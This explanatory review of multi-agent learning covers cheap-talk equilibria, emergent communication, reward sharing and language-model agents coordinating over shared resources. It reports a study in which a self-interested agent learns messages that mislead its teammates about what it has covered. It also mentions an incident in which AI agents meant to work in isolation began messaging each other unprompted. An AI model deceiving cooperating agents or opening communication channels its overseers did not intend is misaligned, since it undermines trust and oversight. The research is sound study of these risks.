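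Exact reports would not last, because if B believed every number, A would report θ + 0.1. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would then add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982 that in equilibrium the sender can reveal only which of several intervals contains θ. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the number of intervals is at most the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so A can convey at most two distinct messages, such as "little" and "much".

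The boundary between them, a, must be a point at which A doesn't mind which message it sends. On hearing "little", B does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, a/2. On hearing "much", it chooses (1 + a)/2. When θ = a, A would like B to choose a + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between B's two choices:

a + 0.1 = ½ · [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = a/2 + 0.25

This gives a = 0.3. B chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and at the boundary A wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. By the same reasoning, a third message is impossible. Each interval must be 4b = 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three intervals would need a range of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the range is only 1.

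| What A's messages reveal | B's average loss | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Little" or "much" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| θ exactly | 0 | 0.010 |

Both robots gain from the two messages, although their interests partly conflict. Both would gain even more from exact reports, but they can't sustain them because A would do better to exaggerate once B took A's reports as exact. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can't sustain mutual cooperation for much the same reason.

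A smaller bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and at 0.25 or more the messages can carry no information. A larger vocabulary doesn't change these limits. An uninformative equilibrium also always exists, even if the agents' interests are identical, because A gains nothing by sending informative messages if B ignores them, and B gains nothing by attending to messages that are uninformative. Garrido-Merchán concludes that agents that end training with an unused channel may have reached an equilibrium of their game, in which case a bigger channel won't help. They need something that steers learning towards an informative equilibrium, such as the influence reward described earlier.

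The limits change if the sender can commit to a reporting rule in advance. In a standard example that Garrido-Merchán works through, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Without information, the judge acquits everybody. A prosecutor then commits to an investigation that recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Guilt is exactly 50 per cent likely when the investigation recommends conviction, so the judge follows the recommendation and convicts 60 per cent of defendants. The reports determine every verdict, but the judge is still wrong in 30 per cent of cases, now by convicting innocent defendants instead of acquitting guilty ones.

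### Learning to communicate when interests partly conflict

These results concern equilibria, which learning agents may not reach. To see what learners do, researchers built a game with an adjustable degree of conflict. The sender has a target, a random angle on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and names an angle. Each agent's loss is the distance in degrees between that angle and its own target. At b = 0 the agents' interests are identical. At b = 180 their losses always add up to 180, so one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's by the same amount.

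If the message carries no information, the receiver's answer is on average 90 degrees away from each target, so the total loss is 180. A lower total shows that the message carried information, since the agents have no other way to communicate. The agents learned independently, each from its own loss. For each of seven values of b, from 0 to 180 in steps of 30, the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings with five random seeds each.

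The lowest total loss rose steadily with b. Agents communicated successfully when the conflict was moderate, without the extra reward for communicating that earlier experiments had suggested was necessary. From b = 120, information transfer became erratic and negligible. The theory predicts this pattern.

The researchers then let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol, and the total loss fell further. But at b = 120 and 150, the receiver came close to its own target almost every time, and the sender usually lost about b degrees, more than it would have lost without communication. The table shows why this problem isn't visible in the total loss at b = 120.

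| What the receiver does | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without information | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Names its own target | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Names the angle halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The researchers call an exchange communication only if both agents gain, as in the last row. They call the case in the middle row manipulation because one agent gains at the other's expense. Here the receiver exploits the sender by inferring more from the messages than is good for the sender.

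To choose between training settings, the researchers suggest adding the squares of the two losses, which favours an even split. In the table, the squares add up to 7,200 for the halfway answer and 14,400 for manipulation. But guessing without communication gives 16,200, so this measure ranks manipulation as the better of the two. Comparing each agent's loss with and without messages, as described earlier for influence, is more reliable.

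Whether manipulation occurs doesn't depend only on whether the agents send numbers or symbols. A different design with numbers produced communication that benefited both sides, and some runs with symbols ended in manipulation.

The experiment also qualifies the theory. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative code will not survive training if it isn't an equilibrium. At b = 150, the exploited senders were not in equilibrium, since a sender could cut its average loss to 90 by sending random numbers, yet they still conveyed a great deal of information. In general, the agents in these experiments never settled on fixed policies. Equilibrium limits therefore indicate where learning tends to go, but they can't guarantee what agents reveal during training.

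An agent may also have no reason to communicate because it already benefits from silence. The same researchers studied a negotiation in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a set of items and get nothing if they fail to agree in time. The agent that moved first took most of the value when neither could see the other's proposals, but the two split it almost evenly when both could. The researchers then let each agent decide which parts of its proposals to show. The second agent tried to share its proposals, but the first hid everything and kept its advantage.

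Both agents had an incentive to communicate once the rules for an agreement changed to require one agent to repeat the other's last proposal exactly. This is hard to do without information, so both did badly when they could not communicate. When they were given a channel for free symbols, both learned to use it and earned more, though they still collected only a small part of the available value.

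### Messages and signals that help the group

When agents share interests, the value of a channel depends on what they can't see for themselves. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) had two agents jointly steer a point along a star-shaped curve. One agent saw the point's horizontal position clearly and its vertical position only coarsely, and the reverse was true for the other. The researchers could vary each agent's coarse reading from perfectly sharp to no information. Each agent controlled the point's speed along one diagonal, so its actions affected both coordinates.

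Each agent learned a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Each agent also learned to produce messages similar to those its partner produced at the same moment. When acting, an agent compared its own message with the one it received and used whichever better explained its recent observations.

When both agents could see everything, those with a channel did no better than those without, but the advantage of having a channel grew as their views became coarser. A second test suggests that the messages exchanged during play account for only part of this advantage. Nomura and colleagues took the agents that had trained with messages and made each one act on its own messages alone. The agents did clearly worse only when each was completely blind to one coordinate. At intermediate levels of visibility, the difference was small compared with the variation between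 trials, so some of the benefit may have come from learning with a partner's messages rather than from receiving them later.

The agents in this experiment learned to act by imitating recorded expert behaviour, so the results show when messages are useful but not whether agents would discover them through reward. The experiment also used only two agents and three random seeds.

Agents can sometimes coordinate better without sending messages if they all observe the same signal. For example, if two warehouse robots can see the same clock, one can learn to dock in even minutes and the other in odd ones. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) tested this in a simulated fishery with up to 64 independent PPO learners. At every step, each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing. The same effort caught more when there were more fish, and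 the fish could die out. Each agent saw only its own last effort and reward, and a shared number, unrelated to the fish, that counted up and then started again.

This signal raised the joint return by 258 per cent on average across the settings tested, and by 3,306 per cent in the most extreme case. These figures are so large partly because some groups without the signal wiped out the fish early and earned very little. The signal also widened the range of conditions in which the fish survived by 46 per cent on average. Where fish were plentiful, it raised the joint return by less than 10 per cent and slightly slowed learning.

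The signal helped the agents take turns. In one group of four, the first and third agents fished when the number was 1 or 3, and the second and fourth when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40 per cent of their maximum effort. In a group of two with three signal values, the agents took turns on the first two and both rested on the third, which probably gave the fish time to recover. Danassis and colleagues also adapted the listening measure from the previous section and found that the agents depended on the signal most where fish were scarce.

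The agents' interests still conflicted, since each kept its whole catch, but the signal gave them something on which to base different roles. With another standard algorithm, DDPG, however, the fish died out in every setting, with or without the signal.

### One self-interested agent in a cooperative team

A team that has learned to trust its messages is open to exploitation. Blumenkamp and Prorok, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained teams to maximise the joint return while exchanging messages with nearby teammates. They used three tasks on a grid:

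- In coverage, six agents explore a map, and an agent earns reward for each cell that it is the first to visit.
- In split coverage, only the cells in one half of the map bring reward.
- In path planning, sixteen agents each earn reward for every step spent at their own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

Messages raised the cooperative teams' average return per agent from 63.2 to 67.1 in coverage, from 38.9 to 52.9 in split coverage and from 22.4 to 29.1 in path planning.

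The researchers then replaced one team member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own return, while the others' policies stayed fixed. They tested one version of this agent that could send messages and one that couldn't. Finally, the team resumed training with the message-sending agent present. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Agent | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
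|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

With messages, the self-interested agent earned more than twice as much in every task as it did without them, and the others earned less. To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its message. The reconstructions were accurate for the team members but poor for the self-interested agent, whose messages gave the others a false picture of which cells it had covered. Its training ignored the others' returns but did not reward it for deceiving them.

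The self-interested agent's messages reduced the group's total return far more in path planning than in the two coverage tasks. In coverage, the combined return of the five team members and the self-interested agent was about 339 when that agent was silent and 332 when it sent messages. In split coverage, the total was 265 in both cases. The messages changed which agents reached the cells, but almost as many cells were reached. In path planning, the total for all sixteen agents fell from about 438 to 171, because when a team member is kept away from its goal, no other agent collects the reward it loses. On a map where the agents had no resources to compete for, the self-interested agent's messages made no difference.

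Once the team could adapt, its members recovered nearly everything they had lost, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had without communication. In path planning, the self-interested agent's results varied so much between episodes that the size of this drop is uncertain.

The experiment's conditions favoured deception. The team could not respond while the self-interested agent was learning, and that agent's training used information that an independent learner would not have, about how its messages changed the other agents' action probabilities. The results show that a trusted channel makes deception possible, but a group of independent learners might never discover it. Blumenkamp and Prorok left to future work the case in which both sides keep adapting.

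### When opponents can overhear

Even honest messages can hurt their senders if a rival hears them. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) describes a predator-prey game in which each of two predators has to catch one particular prey, but only its teammate knows which, so the predators need to tell each other which prey to chase. The prey don't know which predator is after them unless they can listen in. The predators' reward rises as they get closer to their targets, up to a maximum close to 0.

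| Setting | Average reward over training | Standard deviation | Best reward in a run, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each predator sees its own target | −50.93 | 27.65 | −18.6 |
| Private channel | −64.49 | 42.05 | −17.6 |
| Public channel, which the prey can hear | −129.20 | 75.69 | −24.0 |
| No channel | −119.81 | 69.81 | −43.6 |

The predators did almost as well with a private channel as when they saw the targets directly. On average, this benefit disappeared when the channel was public. The predators had learned a clear code for the two targets in both cases, so Vanneste and colleagues attribute the loss to the prey listening in.

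Whether a public channel is worse than none depends on the measure. Predators with a public channel did slightly worse on average than predators without one, but the difference was small compared with the variation, and there were only five training runs per setting. At their best, predators with the channel did much better, but the best moment of a run is a poor guide to typical performance, especially when two sides are learning to counter each other. The predators also shared parameters and received training signals through the channel, which makes it easier to agree on a code than under independent learning.

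Overhearing does less harm when the listener doesn't compete with the speaker. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, trained two teams, each with one agent that asked about a hidden object and one that answered. In one condition the teams could overhear each other during half of the training, but neither team's reward depended on the other's success. The first team to master the training objects then identified 65.7 per cent of new objects correctly without overhearing, compared with 45.6 per cent for a single team trained alone.

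Part of that gain comes from picking the better of two teams. When Liang and colleagues trained two teams without contact, the better one reached 57.8 per cent and the other 38.3, an average of 48. With overhearing, the losing team reached 23.1 per cent and the average was 44. Training stopped as soon as one team had won, which may have held the loser back, and results varied widely across the ten runs. Overhearing may have helped the winners, but there is no sign that it helped the two teams overall.

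### Language models with a message board

In all these experiments, the agents had either already learned to use a channel or had to learn from scratch. Large language models already know how to write messages, so researchers can test whether they choose to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models. The study followed an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation started exchanging messages without instruction. The agents in the study had not trained together for the task, and their networks did not change during it.

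Each group consisted of five copies of one model. Every agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function on eight inputs of its choice. All five agents had the same eight functions, but nobody told them this. Pooling their results would give them up to 40 observations per function instead of 8. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always answering 0 scored about 0.5.

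In one condition the agents worked without any means of communication. In the other, their instructions included a sentence saying that a shared message board was available. The instructions didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to cooperate. Each model played ten runs per condition. Nine of the 13 models posted messages:

| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Change in score with the board |
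|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | +0.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.582 | +0.023 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.600 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | 0.615 | −0.006 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 0.502 | +0.019 |

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 posted no messages. Only the scores of Argon, Sol and Astra rose substantially. The smaller changes mean little, since Haiku's score rose by 0.014 even though it never posted.

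Fable's agents mostly solved their tasks alone and then posted a summary, and only 4 per cent of them read a message from another agent. Astra's agents usually started on their own and pooled their observations later. In one closely examined run, they had used seven of their eight tests per function before they first compared results. In a comparable run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold back their tests until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and they then divided the remaining tests among themselves. Earlier planning could explain why Argon gained most, but the evidence is a small number of runs and another language model's classification of the messages.

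The agents also posted more when the messages they read were relevant. With 16 tests per function, Sol's agents posted about equally often before first reading another agent's message, whether they shared all their functions (3.6 posts per run) or none (3.4). After that, they posted another 31.8 times per run if they shared functions and another 7.7 times if they didn't. With only four tests per function, pooling data could have helped a great deal, but Sol and Astra gained little. They asked for general advice but rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions. With 32 tests, the gains largely disappeared, and some agents decided that they had enough data of their own.

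This was an easy setting for honest communication. The agents did not compete and posting didn't lower anyone's score, so nobody had a reason to mislead. In the terms of the sender-receiver games, the bias was zero. All the agents in a group were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier to agree on a format and a plan. Eichhorn and colleagues did not test groups of different models.

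A further experiment with five of the models tested whether agents need a message board. It replaced the board with a shared folder containing a file in which a fictitious agent asked to exchange data. The instructions mentioned neither the folder nor other agents, but told each agent to explore its workspace and read the files there. Sol and Astra wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the request. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to make contact.

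## When interaction among agents raises or lowers the group's result

The message-board experiment compared the same models on the same tasks with and without a board, so the difference in scores can be attributed to the board. Many claims that agents do better or worse together rest on weaker comparisons or on comparisons that test something else.

### What to compare a group with

Suppose the two warehouse robots that take turns at the charging point deliver 26 parcels per shift. Researchers could compare this with at least four other results (the numbers are again invented):

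| Baseline | Parcels | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| One robot alone in the warehouse | 16 | A second robot adds 10 parcels, though each robot now delivers only 13 |
| Two robots that trained alone and then share the warehouse | 18 | Learning in each other's presence adds 8 |
| Two robots trained on a shared team reward | 24 | Separate rewards work better here, by 2 |
| The best attainable result, from a central scheduler | 30 | The pair is still 4 short |

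Interaction can improve a group's result by one comparison and worsen it by another. In Commons Harvest, seven agents did much better when they shared rewards, but they still collected less than one agent alone. The measure also has to suit groups of different sizes. If success means that every agent reaches the goal, as in Yamaguchi's grid experiments, larger groups can score lower even if no single agent does worse.

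In a purely competitive game, the joint return does not measure how well the agents play, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Researchers instead test whether training against rivals makes agents more skilful by having them play opponents from outside the training group.

### Teamwork in simulated football

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents by reinforcement learning to play two-against-two football. Every match used four agents picked at random, so teammates and opponents kept changing. Each agent learned from its own experience, but learning was not fully independent, because an agent that fell behind could copy a stronger agent's network and take on slightly altered training settings.

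Agents received rewards for scoring, penalties for conceding, and small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal, but no reward for passing. The procedure that replaced weak agents also adjusted how much each reward counted, and the reward for running towards the ball soon lost importance.

The researchers measured teamwork in three ways:

- They recorded match statistics. Teammates at first crowded around the ball and later spread out. Passes did not become more common overall, but passes of more than 10 metres did, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.
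- They replaced part of what an agent observed, such as its teammate's position, with ten other possible values, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The teammate's position came to matter more than the position of either opponent.
- They set up a test in which an agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate stood to one side. Early in training, agents completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, they completed 76 and 56, and interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

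The changed observations and the passing test are better evidence of coordination than the match statistics, because agents could make more long passes just by kicking better.

Liu and colleagues measured skill against three fixed opponents, which were teams chosen from earlier training. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. A single rating would have hidden this cycle, because Elo ratings placed B first and A fifth of ten teams. The researchers therefore used a weighted average of the goal difference against all three.

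The experiment shows that teamwork can develop among agents that compete, but it had no comparable group that learned without opponents, so it doesn't measure how much the competition contributed.

### Drones that race a rival

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) made that comparison using pairs of simulated racing drones trained with PPO. A drone received a reward of 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns. Each drone had its own policy and critic, and the researchers call the method independent. But each critic received both drones' states, so learning was not fully independent in the sense used here.

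For comparison, they trained one drone alone with the same reward, another alone with a reward for every bit of progress towards the next gate, and a pair with rewards for progress and overtaking. They then raced the resulting policies against each other on two tracks, each with and without obstacles, 50 times per pairing.

The drones trained with a rival and the racing reward won 91 per cent of these races on average. Several details qualify this figure:

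- On the tracks with obstacles, the drone trained alone for progress never completed a three-lap run. Flying around an obstacle means moving away from the gate, which this reward penalises. A win there shows only that the other drone could finish.
- The closest comparison is with the drone trained alone on the same reward, because only the rival was missing. On the simpler track without obstacles, the drone trained with a rival won 62 per cent of those races. The researchers attribute its lower win rates there partly to collisions and erratic opponents.
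- After training a pair, the researchers kept the drone with the higher total reward and discarded the other. A drone trained alone had no such second chance.

Even so, on the harder track, which had obstacles, the racing reward worked much better when drones trained against a rival. A drone trained alone with the same reward failed every three-lap run there. As a rival improves, a drone has to fly faster to earn the larger rewards. The trained drones also responded to their opponents. On the harder track, one drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 after the rival crashed, when the drone no longer had to take risks to stay in front.

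The policies also worked on real drones, though each pairing raced only three times. Pasumarti and colleagues found that real drones trained against a rival with the racing reward flew closer to their simulated speed than those trained alone for progress. However, one unfamiliar opponent, trained on progress and overtaking, flew so erratically that all three races against it ended in draws. In two of those races, the drone trained on the racing reward crashed while clearly ahead. Cross-play can thus reveal weaknesses in competitors as well as in partners.

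### When more competition and more sharing both fail

Competition did not help in Multi-Agent Craftax, a world resembling the video game Minecraft. Ye, Tao and Jaques trained four agents there with independent PPO (*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, 2025). An agent earned a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it reached each of 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making a pickaxe. It also earned 0.1 for each point of health it gained and was penalized 0.1 for each point it lost.

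Agents in a group achieved about as much overall as an agent alone, and reached some of the harder achievements more often. This may be partly because they could use each other's crafting tables, which agents need to make tools. When an agent used a table, another agent had placed it more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent expected if agents picked tables at random. Placing a table is therefore a form of cooperation, though it doesn't necessarily involve coordination.

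Ye and colleagues then tried two changes to the rewards, and both reduced achievements. In one, an agent received a reward of 1 for attacking another agent and lost 0.5 when attacked. In the other, all four agents shared one reward.

The attack reward encouraged agents to do something other than the task. Agents are rewarded only once for each achievement, but they can attack repeatedly and receive the same reward each time. An attack also takes 1 point of health from the victim and gives the attacker 0.5. Overall, it raises the group's total training reward by about 0.45 without bringing an achievement, so the group could appear to improve by that measure while achieving less. Agents also kept further apart, and those that died could achieve nothing more. In the drone races, by contrast, agents had to fly well to beat a rival.

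Ye and colleagues suggest that the shared reward failed because it was a noisier signal. An agent that receives a quarter of the reward for every agent's achievements can't easily learn which of its own actions helped. Agents stayed closer together under the shared reward, but this had no evident benefit. When the researchers rewarded agents directly for staying near one another, achievements fell again, probably because the agents explored less and collected fewer resources.

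The agents also didn't learn much from watching an expert. A new agent trained alongside an expert reached 14.4 achievements per episode when it could see the expert and 15.4 when it couldn't, a difference within the margin of error. The expert averaged only 15.8, so there was little room for improvement.

### Sharing rewards within smaller teams

If one reward for everybody is too noisy, agents could share rewards within smaller teams. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested this with six PPO agents in Cleanup, where somebody has to clean the river before apples grow. Each agent received its team's average reward, and the teams did not compete for a prize. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six selfish agents, and more than six agents that shared all rewards.

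A second study mixed these schemes. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each of the six agents the reward

ψ · (its own reward) + φ · (its team's average) + ω · (the average of all six)

where the three weights add up to 1. There were three teams of two. Sharing moves rewards between agents without changing their total, so the joint return is six times the mean:

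| ψ (own) | φ (team) | ω (all six) | Mean return per agent | Joint return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | 1,382 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | 1,499 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | 1,796 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | 1,833 |

The result in the last row is 33 per cent higher than under full sharing. Each agent there keeps a third of its own reward (0.2 + 0.8/6), compared with a sixth under full sharing. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners earned as much as the pickers, so they had little reason to switch. With a little self-interest, two cleaned and four picked. When rewards went mostly to teams of two, two of the three teams each supplied one cleaner, which gave the same division of labour.

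*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains why a team can be too small or too large. A selfish agent has trouble learning the value of cleaning. An agent on a team receives part of the reward if a teammate picks an apple while the agent cleans, so it learns to clean more often. But each additional teammate makes the agent's own contribution harder to detect.

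An agent's effect on the team average is harder to detect in a larger team. Suppose each of n teammates independently earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. An agent's own result changes the average by 1/n, while its teammates' results make the average vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 · √(n − 1)/n. The signal-to-noise ratio is 2/√(n − 1), which is 2 for a team of two, 0.89 for a team of six and 0.5 for a team of seventeen. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change this ratio.

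In a small test environment, a reward became available in one state only after an agent visited another. A single agent achieved 25.2 per cent of the best possible result for its group size, and a pair achieved 66.5 per cent. Further teammates brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, groups of two or four did best. In a group of six, two cleaners tended to work on the same part of the river.

These later experiments put all agents in one team, so a larger team also meant more agents in the environment. Crowding could explain some of the decline. The studies with six agents don't have this problem, because they changed only how agents shared rewards.

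Full sharing works well when its effects are easy to learn. In a prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents, those that shared everything learned to cooperate with everyone, the best possible result, so smaller teams could at most match it. Cleanup is harder because agents have to find complementary roles through thousands of small movements.

### Seven agents and a limited resource

The agents in the football, racing, Craftax and Cleanup experiments learned by reinforcement learning. Other recent studies, like Riedl's guessing-game experiment, use language models whose weights stay fixed.

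In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had N = 7 agents compete for a resource that C of them can use at once, such as charging slots. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If at most C agents try, each of them scores 1 and the others lose 1. If more than C try, the system is overloaded, and the scores are reversed.

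Small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, received the demand in recent rounds as a string of digits and predicted the next one. A separate program added up the probabilities a model gave to demand of C or less. Call this sum m. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − m)

where p is a number attached to each agent. At p = 1 the agent follows its model's prediction, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

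| Level | Agents | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses with probability C/N | Not needed |
| 2 | Identical models | Adapts |
| 3 | Different models | Fixed at 1 |
| 4 | Different models | Adapts |
| 5 | Different models, plus a program that groups agents with similar p | Adapts |

The adaptation that Johnson calls reinforcement learning adjusts only one number per agent, p. The groups at level 5 also depend on a mechanism Johnson added, so they are not evidence that the models form groups by themselves.

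When capacity (C) was low, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. At C = 4 and above, levels 4 and 5 did best. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, where N is the number of agents, and the crossover was similar in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

Level 1 is simple enough to calculate. At C = 2, each agent tries with probability 2/7, and the system is overloaded if three or more try:

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7 · (2/7) · (5/7)⁶ − 21 · (2/7)² · (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32

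Even the best level, level 1, overloads in about 32 per cent of rounds. It also has an unfair advantage, because Johnson gives its agents the correct access rate, C/N, while the other agents know neither C nor N. Comparing level 1 with the rest therefore doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. Johnson recommends "identical cheap firmware" for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but this firmware would need to know how many cars and stations there are.

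A group can have low overload and still use the resource poorly. Overload is zero, for example, if no agent tries to use the resource. At level 5 with ample capacity, demand stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

At C = 1, the system at level 5 was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet agents that followed their model's prediction won 84.2 per cent of the time. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 percentage points of their win rate must have come from not using the resource while others overloaded it.

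The scoring rule itself favours overload when capacity is scarce. The table gives the sum of all seven scores when demand exactly matches capacity and when one agent too many tries:

| C | Exactly C agents try | C + 1 agents try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 3 | −5 |

The advantage switches at C = 3, or C/N = 0.43, close to the crossover that Johnson observed. Johnson attributes the crossover to the capacity becoming large enough to fit each opposing group, usually of three agents. The scoring rule may also contribute. The joint score and the overload rate can give opposite results, so a claim that the group did worse should specify the measure.

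### How similar choices waste capacity

Overload depends on how much demand varies as well as on its average, and demand varies more when agents' choices move together. Suppose seven agents each try to use the resource half the time, for an average demand of 3.5. If they choose independently, the standard deviation of demand is 1.3. If they act in groups of three, three and one, it is 2.2, and if all seven always do the same, it is 3.5. Johnson reasons similarly that splitting the agents into groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce because smaller groups prevented all seven from moving at once.

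Agents can also crowd together because they respond to the same information in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied this with prompted language models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job to complete and chose between two simulated servers, A and B. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as unavailable.

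In the main test, nine agents had one round left. A could process six jobs and B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight. The researchers showed every agent a record that A had just processed a job. Four of the five models tested then sent all or nearly all valid requests to A, completing about six jobs and leaving B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.88.

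Agents that can't see each other's choices can't be expected to split perfectly between A and B. If all nine choose A independently with the same probability, the group can expect to complete at most 7.40 jobs, which it does when that probability is 0.74. Conflicting interests explain little of the shortfall. If every agent cared only about its own job, knew the capacities and the number of rivals, and played the symmetric equilibrium, each would choose A with probability 0.81, and the group could expect to complete 7.29 jobs. Even for selfish agents, all choosing A is a mistake, because when eight others choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of completing its job there but is certain to complete it at B.

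No model reached 7.40 with or without the shared record, so sharing it did not create the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 2.12 jobs without the record and 6.00 with it. The shared evidence helped each Sol agent find the working server but gave the agents no way to spread out.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them.

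| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A almost equally often in both conditions with numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), but completed two more jobs per group when the agents had different numbers. When they had the same number, whole groups chose the same server. This is strong evidence that the correlation between choices, rather than the average choice, caused the loss. Using different numbers did not help Haiku, which always chose A regardless of the number.

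Telling the agents how many rivals they had did not reliably help, because they all received the same information. An explicit rule helped Sol and Haiku, which completed 7.46 jobs on average when agents with numbers below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest A. Similar choices also do no harm when there is enough capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or two rounds instead of one, server A could handle every job even if all the agents chose it.

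### Separate agents or one coordinator

One agent acting for everybody can divide a resource without having to guess what others will do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. These agents, too, were prompted language models, not agents trained together by reinforcement learning. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings:

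- researchers share a budget for computing jobs
- programmers need changes merged before a deadline
- patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends share a food order or a trip booking.

The requests compete, but sensible compromises exist. The table gives results for teams whose agents could send messages. Results for the first two settings are percentages of the highest attainable value. Results for the clinic are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

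| Setting | Model | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging changes | Claude Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

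The best attainable result matters here because the coordinator falls far short of it. With the computing budget, Opus lost 36 points even when one agent handled everything, and dividing the work among separate agents lost another 34. The coordinator also has all the users' requests and can act on all of them, so the 34-point gap reflects differences in information and authority as well as in the number of agents.

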